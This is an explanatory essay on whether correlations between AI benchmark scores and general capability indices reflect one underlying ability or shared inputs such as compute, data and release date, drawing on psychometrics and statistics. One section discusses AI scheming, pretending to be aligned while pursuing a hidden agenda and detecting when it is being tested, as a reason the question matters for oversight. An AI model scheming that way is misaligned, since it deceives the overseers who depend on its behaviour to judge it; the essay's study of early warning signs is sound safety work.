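# Common-cause confounding in correlations between AI capability indices and specific skills

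## The question: one ability, or many that rise together?

Companies that build AI models test each new release on a wide range of tasks, such as mathematics, programming and operating a computer. Newer models tend to beat older ones on nearly all of these tasks, so scores on one task correlate with scores on the others and with any index that combines them. Such correlations can mislead when they come from a common cause, or confounder, which raises two quantities and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Across a primary school, for instance, children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because age increases both. For AI models, the suspected common cause is a set of shared inputs. Newer models get more compute (the computing power spent on training), more data, better algorithms and more work after the main training run.

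In a hypothetical example, a research group writes a test of how well a model keeps track of what each character in a story knows, and runs it on twenty models released between 2022 and 2026. The oldest model answers 15% of the questions correctly and the newest 90%. The group then compares the models' scores with their values on a published index of general capability and finds a correlation of 0.9. One member concludes that this skill is the same thing as general capability, so the group can use the index instead of running the test on future models.

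That conclusion may be right, but the argument for it assumes, without saying so, that two scores which rise together this closely must come from the same ability. Twenty models spread over four years cannot show this, because the newest differ from the oldest in almost everything that went into them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, writes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that "models separated by years differ on almost any task". How much evidence the 0.9 correlation provides depends on how the index works and on what a correlation measures.

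### Benchmarks and the capability index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierMath consists of hard mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified of programming tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because models of quite different ability can all score zero if the tasks are too hard for them, or close to 100% if the tasks are too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months, so no single one can compare models released many years apart.

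A capability index gets round this by computing a single number for a model's general capability from its scores on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method is the one that Ho and colleagues worked out, and it borrows from item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The score to expect from a given model on a given benchmark is

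expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as capability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. The slope sets how quickly the score changes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ECI on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models sharply when their capability is near its difficulty, but provides very little information about other models.

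Epoch AI can't observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so it estimates them all at once from a table of scores. Many cells in the table are empty because few models take every benchmark, but the estimates are possible because the sets of benchmarks that models take overlap. Suppose models P and Q have both taken one benchmark, and models Q and R another. Q's two results show roughly how much harder the second benchmark is than the first, and with enough links of this kind, P and R can be placed on one scale although they have no benchmark in common. The fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce the scores in the table. The current version produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval. It excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

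The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The procedure uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, developer or training compute. This avoids assuming that newer or larger models are better, but it also means the index contains no information about why scores went up.

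The existence of the index does not show that there is one ability for it to measure. Ho and colleagues assume a single number per model for simplicity, and say outright that capabilities do not reduce to one. The same procedure would return one number per model from a table of unrelated skills, though it would predict the scores badly. Even when the index predicts scores well overall, individual models can depart from it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can have a mathematics index of 160 and a general one of 155. Such a model is as good at mathematics as a generally stronger model would be expected to be, but is weaker in other areas.

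### What a correlation measures

The correlation coefficient, *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Computing it for the twenty models in the example starts with expressing each model's test score and index value as distances from their respective averages, in standard deviations. *r* is the average, across models, of the product of these two distances. If the models that are above average on the test are also above average on the index, and the weak ones are weak on both, the products are positive and *r* is close to 1. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% and leaves 19% unexplained.

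The coefficient doesn't show what affects what. It also depends as much on the choice of models as on the two tests. If the group adds five weak models from 2020 to its sample, *r* will probably rise because those models score lowest on both tests, even though neither the skill nor the index has changed.

The relation between two benchmarks is often curved because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI compares benchmarks by rank correlation, which replaces each score with the model's place in the order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the gaps between models on the ECI scale come largely from the S-shaped curve that the method assumes for every benchmark. Other curves can fit the same scores equally well, and would space the models differently while mostly keeping their order. Using ranks avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove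 the effect of a common cause, since a model's rank can rise with its release date just as its score can.

If nearly every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated, a single statistical dimension can summarise much of the table of scores. A dimension that accounts for most of the variation is called a general factor. The idea comes from the psychology of intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain the pattern. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that many small independent influences could produce the same pattern, provided that different tests draw on overlapping sets of them. A general factor therefore summarises correlations and is not by itself evidence of a cause. The same caution applies to the ECI, which Epoch AI itself likens to an IQ test.

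A common way to compute such a dimension is to find the first principal component. This is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with the weights chosen so that their squares add up to 1 and the sum varies as much as possible from model to model. When all the scores rise together, the weights are all positive and the component is roughly an overall average. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, with weights at right angles to those of the first. The first component's share of the total variation shows how close the table is to one-dimensional, but again it doesn't identify the cause. In a table of height, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic for children between five and fifteen, the first component would account for a very large share of the variation and would mostly reflect age.

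### Two explanations of the same scores

On the single-ability explanation, skills rise together because they all depend on one general ability. In a causal graph of this explanation, arrows run from compute, data and training methods to general ability, and only general ability has arrows to mathematics, programming and the new skill in the invented test.

Under the shared-inputs explanation, the skills are separate abilities that rise together because the same inputs improve each of them. In the diagram, arrows run directly from compute, data and training methods to mathematics, programming and the new skill, with no middle node and no arrows between skills.

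Under either graph, the new test correlates highly with the index when the inputs differ greatly across the sample. The graphs differ in what happens when someone changes an input relevant to only one skill. Suppose a developer removes from the training data every text that would teach a model to track what other people know. If all skills depend on one ability, removing those texts can hurt the new skill only by lowering that ability, which hurts the other skills too. If the skills are separate, the new skill drops and the index barely changes. A mixed graph, with a general node and some arrows that bypass it, is also possible and perhaps more likely than either pure one. The question then is how much of a given skill comes through the general node.

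Greg Burnham draws much the same distinction in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, calling the two cases "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the contingent world, there are many abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together. Burnham argues that benchmark scores therefore look roughly the same in both worlds. AlphaGo is a precedent for the contingent world, since it played go better than any human but could do nothing else. Language models are a precedent for the deep world, since training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text was enough for them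 to overtake specialised systems at a range of language tasks.

The contingent world is a special case of the shared-inputs explanation. In Burnham's version, developers work on each ability separately, and customers' demands happen to make the abilities improve together. But separate abilities can also improve together without separate work on each, if training a larger model on more text makes it better at many unrelated things. Burnham proposes testing for the contingent world by finding a benchmark of something unusual, free of leaked answers, and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. Burnham sees two obstacles to this test: outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly get disproportionate attention. A third obstacle is that if extra compute and text improve even skills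 that no developer targeted, an unusual benchmark will correlate with the index even when there is no single underlying ability. A high correlation would therefore be evidence against the contingent world as Burnham describes it, but much weaker evidence against shared inputs in general.

Some recent statements from the AI industry lean towards the deep view. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. This claim is about where abilities come from, and a single origin is compatible with both graphs. Learning to predict text might build one ability that serves every task, or many abilities that all improve as the predictions do.

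### Why the answer matters for scheming

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes AI scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", and compares it to a stock trader breaking the law to earn more and then hiding the evidence. A trader who is very good at this looks as law-abiding as an honest one, and more successful. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model is not scheming, so researchers look for earlier signs in the skills that scheming requires.

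*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) lists goal-directedness among these skills, along with situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it. Having these skills is different from being inclined to use them, and a capability index could at best provide evidence about the skills. The usual expectation is that they will grow along with a model's other abilities. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says models may get better at scheming as they get better at helpful tasks involving long-term planning, and OpenAI expects stronger models to be better at scheming. Under either explanation, the skills would grow together with other abilities for as long as the inputs keep growing together.

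If the skills for scheming follow from one general ability, a developer could work out the index level at which they become dangerous and have safeguards ready before a model reaches it. But nobody could then remove these skills from a model without making it worse at everything. If the skills merely share inputs with general capability, the index is a reliable warning only while those inputs increase together. A developer who trains a model heavily on long unsupervised tasks might make it much more goal-directed than its index value suggests. Another who keeps descriptions of AI safety tests out of the training data might limit situational awareness even as the index rises.

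Developers have begun to discuss limits that would depend on general measures like these. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training) and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. If the skills for scheming come mainly from that stage, a limit on loss alone would miss them. The ECI uses the scores of finished models, so it does reflect reinforcement learning, but only to the extent that its benchmarks test the skills that this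 training develops.

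## How shared inputs produce a correlation

Two unrelated skills will correlate if both improve from year to year. How strongly they correlate depends on the range of release dates in the sample and on how far individual models fall from the trend.

### A trend is enough

Suppose a model's score on a skill has two parts: a trend that depends only on the release date, and some variation peculiar to that model and that skill. Let *T* be the release date in years, counted from the average date, and let one unit of either skill be an average year's progress. The scores on two skills are then

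*X* = *T* + *e*₁

*Y* = *T* + *e*₂

The skill-specific parts, *e*₁ and *e*₂, average zero and have the same variance, *s*². They are independent of the date and of each other. The scores have no ceiling, so they are more like ECI values than percentages.

Both scores average zero, so their correlation is the average of *X* times *Y*, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying *T* + *e*₁ by *T* + *e*₂ gives four terms, and the three that contain an *e* average out to zero because of the independence. That leaves the variance of *T*. Each score has a variance of Var(*T*) + *s*², and since the two standard deviations are equal, their product is that same variance. So

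*r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + *s*²)

The formula has no term for a connection between the skills. The correlation approaches 1 as the dates spread out and falls towards zero as they bunch together. If the skills improve at different rates, the formula is longer but behaves the same way. If one skill declines while the other improves, the correlation is negative.

For dates spread evenly over *L* years, Var(*T*) is *L*²/12, or 1.33 for four years. In the earlier example, a research group found a correlation of 0.9 between a new test and a capability index across twenty models released over four years. Setting *r* to 0.9 gives an *s* of 0.38 years, so two unrelated skills would correlate at 0.9 if a typical model were four or five months ahead of or behind the trend on each. An index makes high correlations even easier to reach, because averaging over many skills removes most of its scatter.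 With an *s*² of 0.25, two unrelated skills correlate at 0.84 over four years, but either correlates at 0.92 with an index that follows the trend exactly.

### Three worlds

The formula describes a world without any general ability. Two other worlds with quite different causes give almost the same pooled correlation. In all three, skills rise by one unit a year and the skill-specific variance is 0.25, so a typical model is half a year ahead of or behind the trend.

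In world A the skills are separate and have only the date in common. Over four years of evenly spaced releases, *r* is 1.33 / 1.58, or 0.84. If the group includes only models from a six-month window, Var(*T*) falls to 0.021 and *r* to 0.08. Controlling for date, by subtracting the trend from both scores before correlating them, brings *r* to zero.

World B has one general ability on which both skills depend. It rises by one unit a year, and models released on the same day also differ in it, with a variance of 0.25. Both skills share this variance, so it is added to Var(*T*) in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. The correlation is 1.58 / 1.83, or 0.86, over four years and 0.271 / 0.521, or 0.52, within six months. After controlling for date, it is still 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.50.

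In world C the skills are separate again, but some developers can afford more compute than others. The extra compute raises both of a model's skills by the same amount, and this amount has a variance of 0.25 among models with the same release date. The arithmetic is the same as in world B.

| | Four years of releases | Six months of releases | After controlling for date |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: separate skills, only the date in common | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0 |
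| World B: one general ability | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| World C: separate skills, compute differs at each date | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The pooled correlations differ by 0.02, which is too small for any realistic sample of models to detect. Controlling for date clearly separates world A from world B, but it doesn't separate B from C. More models or more skills wouldn't help, because the general ability in B and the effect of extra compute in C are the same term in the equations. A group that finds a correlation of 0.5 after controlling for date can therefore reject world A, but it still doesn't know whether the correlation comes from a general ability or from differences in compute.

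To get further, the group needs more than dates and scores. If it knew each model's compute, it could hold that constant too, and the correlation would vanish in world C. But the correlation would also vanish in world B if compute is what makes some models more generally able than others, so this adjustment can remove what the group is looking for. Changing an input that matters to only one skill would be a more direct test.

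World C is also simpler than real training because only one input varies at a given date. If compute and data quality varied separately, and mathematics depended more on one and writing more on the other, the scores would have a second dimension. A researcher might take this as a sign that no single ability produces the scores. But a psychologist showed with dice in 1916 that a second dimension can fail to appear even when there is no single ability.

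### Nonsense correlations and common causes

Statisticians knew about the problem of world A long before anyone tested language models. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), Yule compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. Under the usual significance test, the odds against such a value arising by chance are many millions to one. Yule calls the correlation "simply sheer nonsense", though he imagines an enthusiast attributing both declines to the spread of scientific thinking.

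Yule rejected the common explanation that both series depend on time, because he could not regard time itself as a cause and thought the phrase only hinted at some third quantity that changes with it. He blamed the test, which assumes that each year's figures are independent of the last, whereas marriage customs and death rates change gradually. Two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, for example, have zero correlation over a whole cycle. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so their correlation is close to +1 or −1. The most frequent values in short samples are therefore the ones furthest from the true correlation. When Yule set the true correlation at 0.5 and let each sample cover a fifth of a cycle, nearly half the samples gave a value above 0.9, and about one in eight gave a value below −0.8.

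A longer record would eventually fix this for the sine waves, but not for all series. For some series that drift without returning to a fixed level, the correlation seems not to settle on any value as the record grows, even when the series are independent (Johansen, 2007, *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*).

Benchmark scores from 2022 to 2026 cover one short period in which almost everything went up. In Yule's terms, a rise in two skills over that period is not much more than a single observation. World A therefore includes two situations that look alike in the scores. The same inputs may have raised both skills, or each may have risen for its own reason, one because training runs got larger and the other because developers began to buy specialised data. Shared inputs are a far more plausible explanation for AI models than for marriages and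 deaths, since newer models are known to get more compute and data. But the evidence for this explanation comes from what is known about how companies train models, and the correlation adds very little to it.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach formalized the idea of a common cause in a book published in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they are independent once that cause is held fixed. In Reichenbach's term, the cause "screens off" one event from the other. In his example, the leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat together. If the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise,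 each is ill on 17% of nights. Both would be ill on 2.9% of nights if the illnesses were unrelated, but the actual figure is 7.3%. On nights with bad food, however, the chance that both are ill is 64%, the product of their separate 80% chances, so learning that one actor is ill on such a night doesn't change the probability that the other is.

Trends are a difficult case for the principle. Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen for centuries, with no apparent common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply close to Yule's, that successive years are not independent draws from one stable distribution, so the correlation is not the kind the principle covers. It adds that this reply may exclude too much, because an actor who is ill today is likely to be ill tomorrow, so successive days of illness are not independent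 either.

Reichenbach's principle also explains why controlling for date fails in world C. Date and compute are both common causes there, and fixing one leaves the correlation that comes from the other. Controlling for a coarse measure of a common cause also usually leaves some correlation. If the group sorted its models by calendar year instead of using exact dates, it would find a correlation of 0.25 within each year even in world A, because models from December would still be ahead of models from January on both skills.

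### The dispute over a general factor

Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people have one general ability or many, the same question that arises for models. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman tested how finely 24 village children could distinguish tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with three people's ratings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, averaging 0.38.

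Age plays the same part in this work as release date does for AI models, and Spearman already had the partial correlation formula for removing its influence. In another small group of children, fine discrimination had a correlation of −0.39 with intelligence. Removing the influence of age changed this to +0.41, though the group was so small that Spearman took the result as little more than a warning. At a boys' school, older boys ranked higher in the class order but were no better at telling tones apart. Removing the influence of age from the class order raised its correlation with pitch discrimination from 0.45 to 0.69. A trend can thus hide a relation when it affects only one of the two scores. If newer models were better at most things but no better at a particular skill, a correlation pooled across release dates could understate how closely that skill follows general ability among models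 of the same date.

In Spearman's theory, each test score depends on a general factor shared by all the tests and a specific factor unique to that test. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the correlations between tests as well as their positive sign. If only the general factor connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with that factor. For example, if mathematics correlates with the factor at 0.9 and vocabulary at 0.6, mathematics must correlate 1.5 times as strongly as vocabulary with every other test. A table of correlations with such constant ratios is called a perfect hierarchy, and Spearman took tables that came close to this pattern as proof of the general factor.

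*A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) produced a hierarchy of this kind from dice. Ten imaginary tests drew on 145 dice, and a boy's score on a test was the total of its dice. Of these dice, 109 belonged to one test each and 36 belonged to several, but none belonged to more than five, so nothing resembling a general factor was present. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. For example, two tests with 20 and 21 dice shared five, so their correlation was 5 / √420, or 0.24. Thomson chose the overlaps so that the whole table differed by only 0.016 on average from a perfect hierarchy with a real general factor. A researcher would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two tables apart. Thomson and his students then threw the dice for a class of 36 imaginary boys, and the results passed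 Spearman's criterion.

Spearman objected that nobody would get such an arrangement at random. Thomson agreed but replied that this was irrelevant, because if even one arrangement without a general factor meets a criterion, meeting it cannot prove that a general factor exists. He also warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, and thought the mathematics left the question entirely open. For AI models, the dice could represent narrow abilities, or bodies of training data that each help with several benchmarks.

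Thomson later turned the counterexample into a theory of the mind, in which each task draws a sample from a large pool of elementary "bonds". Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that if every bond can contribute to any task, the pool is just general ability divided into pieces. This is a fair criticism of the later theory, but it doesn't apply to the dice of 1916, none of which contributed to more than half of the tests. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other difficulties: some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, some apparently unrelated tests correlate more highly than closely related ones, and brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. The evidence from brain damage is the most relevant here because, like an experiment, it can show how abilities depend on each other, which healthy people's scores alone cannot do.

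A third explanation needs neither a general ability nor overlapping ones. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities help each other grow, as when a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make the memory more efficient. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another. Each ability *xᵢ* grows along an S-shaped curve towards a limit *Kᵢ* of its own, and the other abilities push it beyond that limit. Growth stops when

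*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*

where the sum runs over all the other abilities and *Mᵢⱼ* measures how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The simulations had 16 abilities and 1,000 people. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of each other, and every *M* was 0.05. At these settings an average ability ends up at 12, of which 3 comes from its own limit and 9 from the other fifteen abilities. The resulting scores correlated at close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted them well.

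Van der Maas and colleagues got nearly the same correlations when they removed the mutual help and gave each person limits that correlated at 0.5. They call this the "g" scenario, after the usual symbol for the general factor, and say that the correlated limits could reflect one resource or a set of resources that go together. The label therefore covers both World B and World C, which is reasonable for contrasting them with mutual help but doesn't help answer the question about AI models. They also note that their model and a one-factor model are statistically equivalent in some cases, including the simplest one. In other cases, such as when the abilities help each other in a circle, the two models are not equivalent, so a detailed table of scores could sometimes count against one of the explanations.

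Something similar might happen during a language model's training if better reading helps it learn more mathematics from the same textbooks. That would add arrows between the skills to the two causal graphs compared earlier and complicate the test of changing one input. In the simulated case, lowering one ability's limit by one unit lowers that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. A developer who removed the training texts for one skill and saw small losses in all the others could easily mistake those losses for the effect of a general ability.

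Kovacs and Conway's (2019) process-overlap theory explains the positive correlations between cognitive tests without assuming a general ability. In this theory, IQ is an index of specific abilities, whereas the older view treats it as a reflection of an underlying general ability. IQ would then be like a consumer price index, which is useful for many purposes even though it doesn't reflect any single underlying price. The same conclusion would apply to the ECI.

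### Models are related to each other

Besides affecting what a correlation means, shared inputs make its estimate less precise than the usual margins of error suggest, because these are calculated as if each model were an independent observation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives several reasons why models are not independent. Developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, train on overlapping collections of internet text, and optimise for known benchmarks. Methods also spread between companies. Krakauer groups releases into epochs by their dominant method, and the latest epoch, from September 2024, begins with models that reason at length before answering. If many developers adopt such a method within a year and their models all improve at mathematics and programming, the sample gains many models, but the evidence they add comes largely from one event.

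Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that species on a branching family tree are not independent, so ordinary tests overstate the significance of correlations between traits. According to Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), the paper revolutionised the comparative method by forcing biologists to account for ancestry in their statistics.

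For AI models, the extreme case would be a sample of forty made from only two base models, with twenty fine-tuned versions of each. Suppose the two bases are two units apart on each of two unrelated skills, and fine-tuning adds independent variation with a variance of 0.1. The correlation across the forty models is 0.91 if the same base is better at both skills, and −0.91 if each base is better at one. Either value is nearly six times as large as the standard error for forty independent models with no true correlation. Since the skills are unrelated, the two outcomes are equally likely, and as with Yule's short samples, the true value of zero never appears. Another hundred fine-tuned versions would make the result look more certain without adding any evidence about whether the skills go together, because the sample would still contain only one comparison, between the two bases.

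Real samples lie between this and full independence. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They describe models as ranging in distinctness from new architectures trained from scratch, through fine-tuned and merged models, to replicas. They used a clustering algorithm to remove the most redundant models, which left 2,680. After dropping others that had disappeared from the site, they removed models with the same number of parameters and very similar names, which left 591. Their results were much the same in the larger samples, so near-copies did not produce the correlations. But a filter on names can't detect that two models with unrelated names come from the same base, so the number of independent observations is probably still well below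 591.

Correcting for ancestry is also harder for AI models than for species. The branches of Felsenstein's tree stay separate after they split, but AI developers merge models from different families, copy one another's methods and train new models on text generated by older ones. The models' ancestry is therefore more like a network than a tree, and for many commercial models most of it is secret.

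Losing effective observations matters most in the short time windows that would distinguish world A from world B. Suppose the group finds ten models released within six months of each other and measures a correlation of 0.52 between two skills, the value for world B. Even if all ten were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.87, which includes world A's 0.08. If several of the ten shared a base model, the interval would be wider.

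## Correlations pooled across years of releases

Researchers usually get larger samples by pooling models of every date, size and developer. In surveys of these pooled models, almost all benchmarks correlate positively, typically at around 0.7 or 0.8. But pooling raises these correlations by making the shared inputs vary as widely as possible between models, and some of the surveys' methods raise them further.

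### Nearly every pair of tests correlates

The first large survey is now mainly of historical interest. Ilić and Gignac collected their scores in March 2024, when the average model in their sample solved 18% of the grade-school math word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Across 591 models, correlations between the 12 tests averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. In people, tests of different mental abilities usually correlate at only 0.45 to 0.50.

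Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor with four narrower ones beneath it, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they tried others and settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples. They found the final structure by exploring the same data it describes, so its details are less certain than the general factor.

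The choice of tests explains some of the difference from humans. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three knowledge tests among those nine correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor, and note that none of the tests involved spatial reasoning. Many of the tests were also very long, which raises correlations by reducing the effect of luck on scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

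Recent surveys use harder benchmarks and find correlations at least as strong. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed July 2026 scores from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model under the same conditions. Among the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other.

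Each entry on this leaderboard is a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The same model can appear several times, so the 96 entries represent fewer than 96 independent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. This only weakly confirms Zhu's result because the scores came from the same leaderboard.

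Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time, keeping only those for which every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The write-up mentions both 15 and 17 benchmarks, and one sentence swaps the two category medians. A shorter version in Epoch AI's newsletter has 15 benchmarks and the higher median within categories, which is almost certainly right.

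If the correlations came entirely from a trend common to all skills, the category would make no difference. The gap of 0.11 suggests that two mathematics benchmarks share something that a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark don't. But the gap is small, and Epoch AI concludes that the correlations point to "a common factor driving AI capabilities". This conclusion is reasonable if the common factor is only a statistical summary, but "driving" implies a cause, which these correlations cannot establish.

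### Ability, achievement or size

Ilić and Gignac were careful about what to call their general factor. They define intelligence as the capacity to complete tasks that are new to whoever attempts them, and a model's enormous training text may have included close matches to many of the test questions. They cite the precedent of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued at the time that the win didn't show real intelligence, since IBM had built Watson to play *Jeopardy!* and it would probably do badly on reasoning tests.

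A general factor in the scores could also reflect achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training rather than the ability to succeed at novel tasks. Someone who has studied more, for example, will do better in most subjects. Ilić and Gignac therefore use the term "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence. The achievement explanation resembles the shared-inputs explanation, with training text as the shared input, but only the shared-inputs explanation is an alternative to a single underlying ability. A model could acquire one very general skill from its training text, and its scores would then reflect both achievement and a single ability.

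Ilić and Gignac also had data on one input, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a neural network. Among the 577 models in this comparison, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, with a rank correlation of 0.62. General ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for 29% of the variation in general ability, so most of the variation must come from elsewhere. The amount and quality of training data are obvious candidates, but they didn't have that information for enough models to check.

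Size probably confounds the correlations in this sample more than release date does. In a larger version of the sample, the median model had been on the leaderboard for only 147 days, though a recent submission could still be a version of an older base model. Sizes varied far more, from around 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion. Of the three worlds compared earlier, the sample is closer to world C, in which models of the same date differ in compute, than to world A, in which only the date varies. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that factor models of this kind often measure little more than size.

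### How the range of dates affects a correlation

Release date is the greater concern for Epoch AI's figures, and Epoch AI explains the problem by comparing two benchmarks. The first, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Suppose the second benchmark has scores for five of those models, each released at least a year after the last. Each model is so much stronger than its predecessor that METR's test, and almost any other, will rank them in order of release. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks will therefore be close to 1 regardless of what the second one measures.

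The other benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, consists of questions about long stories and has scores only for models released since December 2024. Those models are similar enough in general capability that two benchmarks can rank them differently. Fiction.liveBench's correlations can therefore be lower even if reading long stories depends on general ability as much as any other skill does. In world A, two skills would correlate at 0.92 over six years of releases but at 0.25 over one year.

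A correlation between two benchmarks uses only the models with scores on both, so only those models' release dates matter. Comparing METR's test with Fiction.liveBench leaves out every model from before December 2024. This is why Epoch AI expects the highest correlations between benchmarks that both cover a wide range of dates, especially if each has scores for only a few models. With few shared models, chance also has a large effect. If two unrelated benchmarks share exactly five models, their rank correlation will still be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

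A high correlation in this survey therefore doesn't show that a benchmark measures general capability well, nor does a low one show that it measures something unusual. Epoch AI says that METR's test and FrontierMath have high correlations even though current models differ on them. The research group in the earlier example, with its twenty models from four years, would learn little from finding that its new test correlates with the index more strongly than Fiction.liveBench does, unless it computed both correlations on the same models.

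### A second dimension

If one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores, the remaining variation might show how skills vary independently of one another. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham looked for such a pattern in the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and most were similar in size. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the largest weight, 0.30, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had one of the smaller ones, 0.19.

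Burnham compared the components with those of random tables of the same shape to see which were larger than chance would produce. The first was far larger, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42) or operating a computer (0.35 and 0.37 on two benchmarks). It gave negative weights to understanding video (−0.35), a second test of vision (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Burnham was unsure what to call this component until a colleague pointed out that it picked out Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and then named it "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

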